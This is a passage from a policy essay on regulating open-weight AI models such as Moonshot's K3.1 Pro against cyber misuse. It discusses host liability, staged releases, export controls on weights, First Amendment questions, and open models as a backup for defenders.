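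Companies that host models have more control. A company that runs K3.1 Pro for customers can check who they are, monitor their requests and cut them off. A company that only rents out machines may not see the prompts, but it knows who pays. In the US, the debate has moved on to whether companies should be liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them would lose business if such restrictions passed, as would small security firms that depend on cheap models.

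Attackers can get around rules for hosts by using a host in a country without such rules or by stealing somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of criminals who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the company's identity would not have helped, because the company was genuine.

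A rule for harness builders could require commercial firms to vet their customers. But anyone can download some harnesses, such as the attack framework PentAGI, and once a harness is public, its author has no more control over it than Moonshot has over K3.

### The publisher's last chance

The most useful time to regulate an open-weight model is just before publication, when the developer can still change it, delay it or withhold the weights. The tests of K3 show that outsiders can examine a model before then. But the British and American testers could not make Moonshot wait, and their finding that the safeguards did not work had no legal consequence.

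A government could require developers to offer a new model only through their own servers for several months before publishing the weights. During that time, defenders could use the model to find and fix flaws while the developer watched for misuse. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only about a month after releasing the model. A longer wait would give defenders more time for repairs, though it would not make the weights safe.

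The US review framework excludes open models. The EU has more reach because its AI Act holds open models with systemic risk to the duties that apply to the most powerful models. The EU could fine a Chinese company that does business in Europe. But if the company left the European market, its models' weights would remain online, and a recall order would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

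### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly by creating an export category for closed models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule left out models with public weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

The exclusion means that export law covers weights that a company already protects but not those that anyone can download. There is a practical reason for this, since a licence controls who receives something and a public download has no list of recipients. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check their customers, and would do little about domestic misuse. It argues for judging each model separately instead.

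Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to US encryption controls in the 1990s. Researchers and programmers published the methods anyway, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. The comparison is imperfect because a small group of programmers could write good encryption software, whereas only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. Stopping one company from publishing would therefore achieve more than stopping one programmer did, but published weights are just as easy to copy as that software was.

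In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The best candidates seem to be advanced chips and access to the closed models that foreign companies distil, because American companies can still withhold both. Another Just Security essay concludes that controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases have spread innovation around the world.

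On October 16, China's government proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and gives other open-source exports a simplified licence.

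The exemption means K3 and K3.1 Pro would stay available. However, Moonshot would still need a simplified licence for a future model, so the Chinese government might be able to stop its publication. The government has a reason to consider this, because criminals can also use Chinese models against Chinese hospitals and banks. For now, neither country's approach restricts weights that are already published.

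### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a government requirement that he get a licence before publishing encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the amendment protected his source code, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2000.

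Those judges emphasized that programmers use source code to communicate ideas. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection because a training process produces them and nobody can read trillions of them as they would source code. A researcher could reply that scientists publish weights so that others can check and build on their work. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a U.S. ban, citing the government's concerns about data collection. A rule based on a model's tested hacking ability would be easier to defend on similar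 grounds than one based on the opinions in its output or its country of origin.

Moonshot probably has no First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad do not have First Amendment rights. Americans who want to download its models might have one, since the court in 1965 protected people's right to receive political publications from abroad.

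Officials would also need legal authority to act. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the Commerce Department could not count on courts to let it extend existing export rules to published weights. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) writes that the court's rulings leave the government "a narrow path". A law would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge if Congress passed it specifically for open-weight models, set a threshold for dangerous abilities, and allowed developers to appeal.

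### The case for open weights in defence

Defenders also benefit from a model that nobody can switch off. When the US directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a test of what happens when one country depends on another's AI. They point out that the directive had no published criteria and, at first, no exemption for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

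Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier AI with access to satellite navigation. Europe built its Galileo system at great expense, even though the US was an ally, because the Americans could deny access to GPS in a crisis. Few countries can afford to do the same with frontier AI. They therefore recommend that countries negotiate guaranteed access, pool resources with their neighbours, run models on their own computers, and keep open-weight models as a backup. They also want continued spending on basic security, since most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings.

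Open weights have practical advantages for smaller organisations as well. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patient data to an AI company, and the developer can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy. The models are also cheap, which benefits attackers too. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

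Restrictions on closed models make open-weight models more valuable as a backup. On December 8, the day AISI published its K3.1 Pro results, Anthropic announced a ban on all customers using Claude for code-breaking, according to Martin. The ban includes researchers who test encryption to repair it. They can still use an open-weight model, although AISI's range tests don't show how good K3.1 Pro is at cryptography.

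The recent increase in disclosed flaws has led at least one prominent writer on open models, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, to reconsider their cyber risks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he describes a wave of critical disclosures in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. He also thinks the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working. Neither the number of flaws nor the strain shows how much open-weight models contributed, because closed models find flaws too.

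A backup model is useful only if the organisation can run it. A small hospital won't buy ten AI chips or hire people to manage them, so it would probably rent K3.1 Pro from a host. US sanctions could still cut off that access. A national government could run the model itself and offer it to hospitals and local authorities, but it would still rely on Chinese companies to publish newer versions. If they stopped, the government could keep using its old copy, but within months its defenders might be facing attackers with better models.
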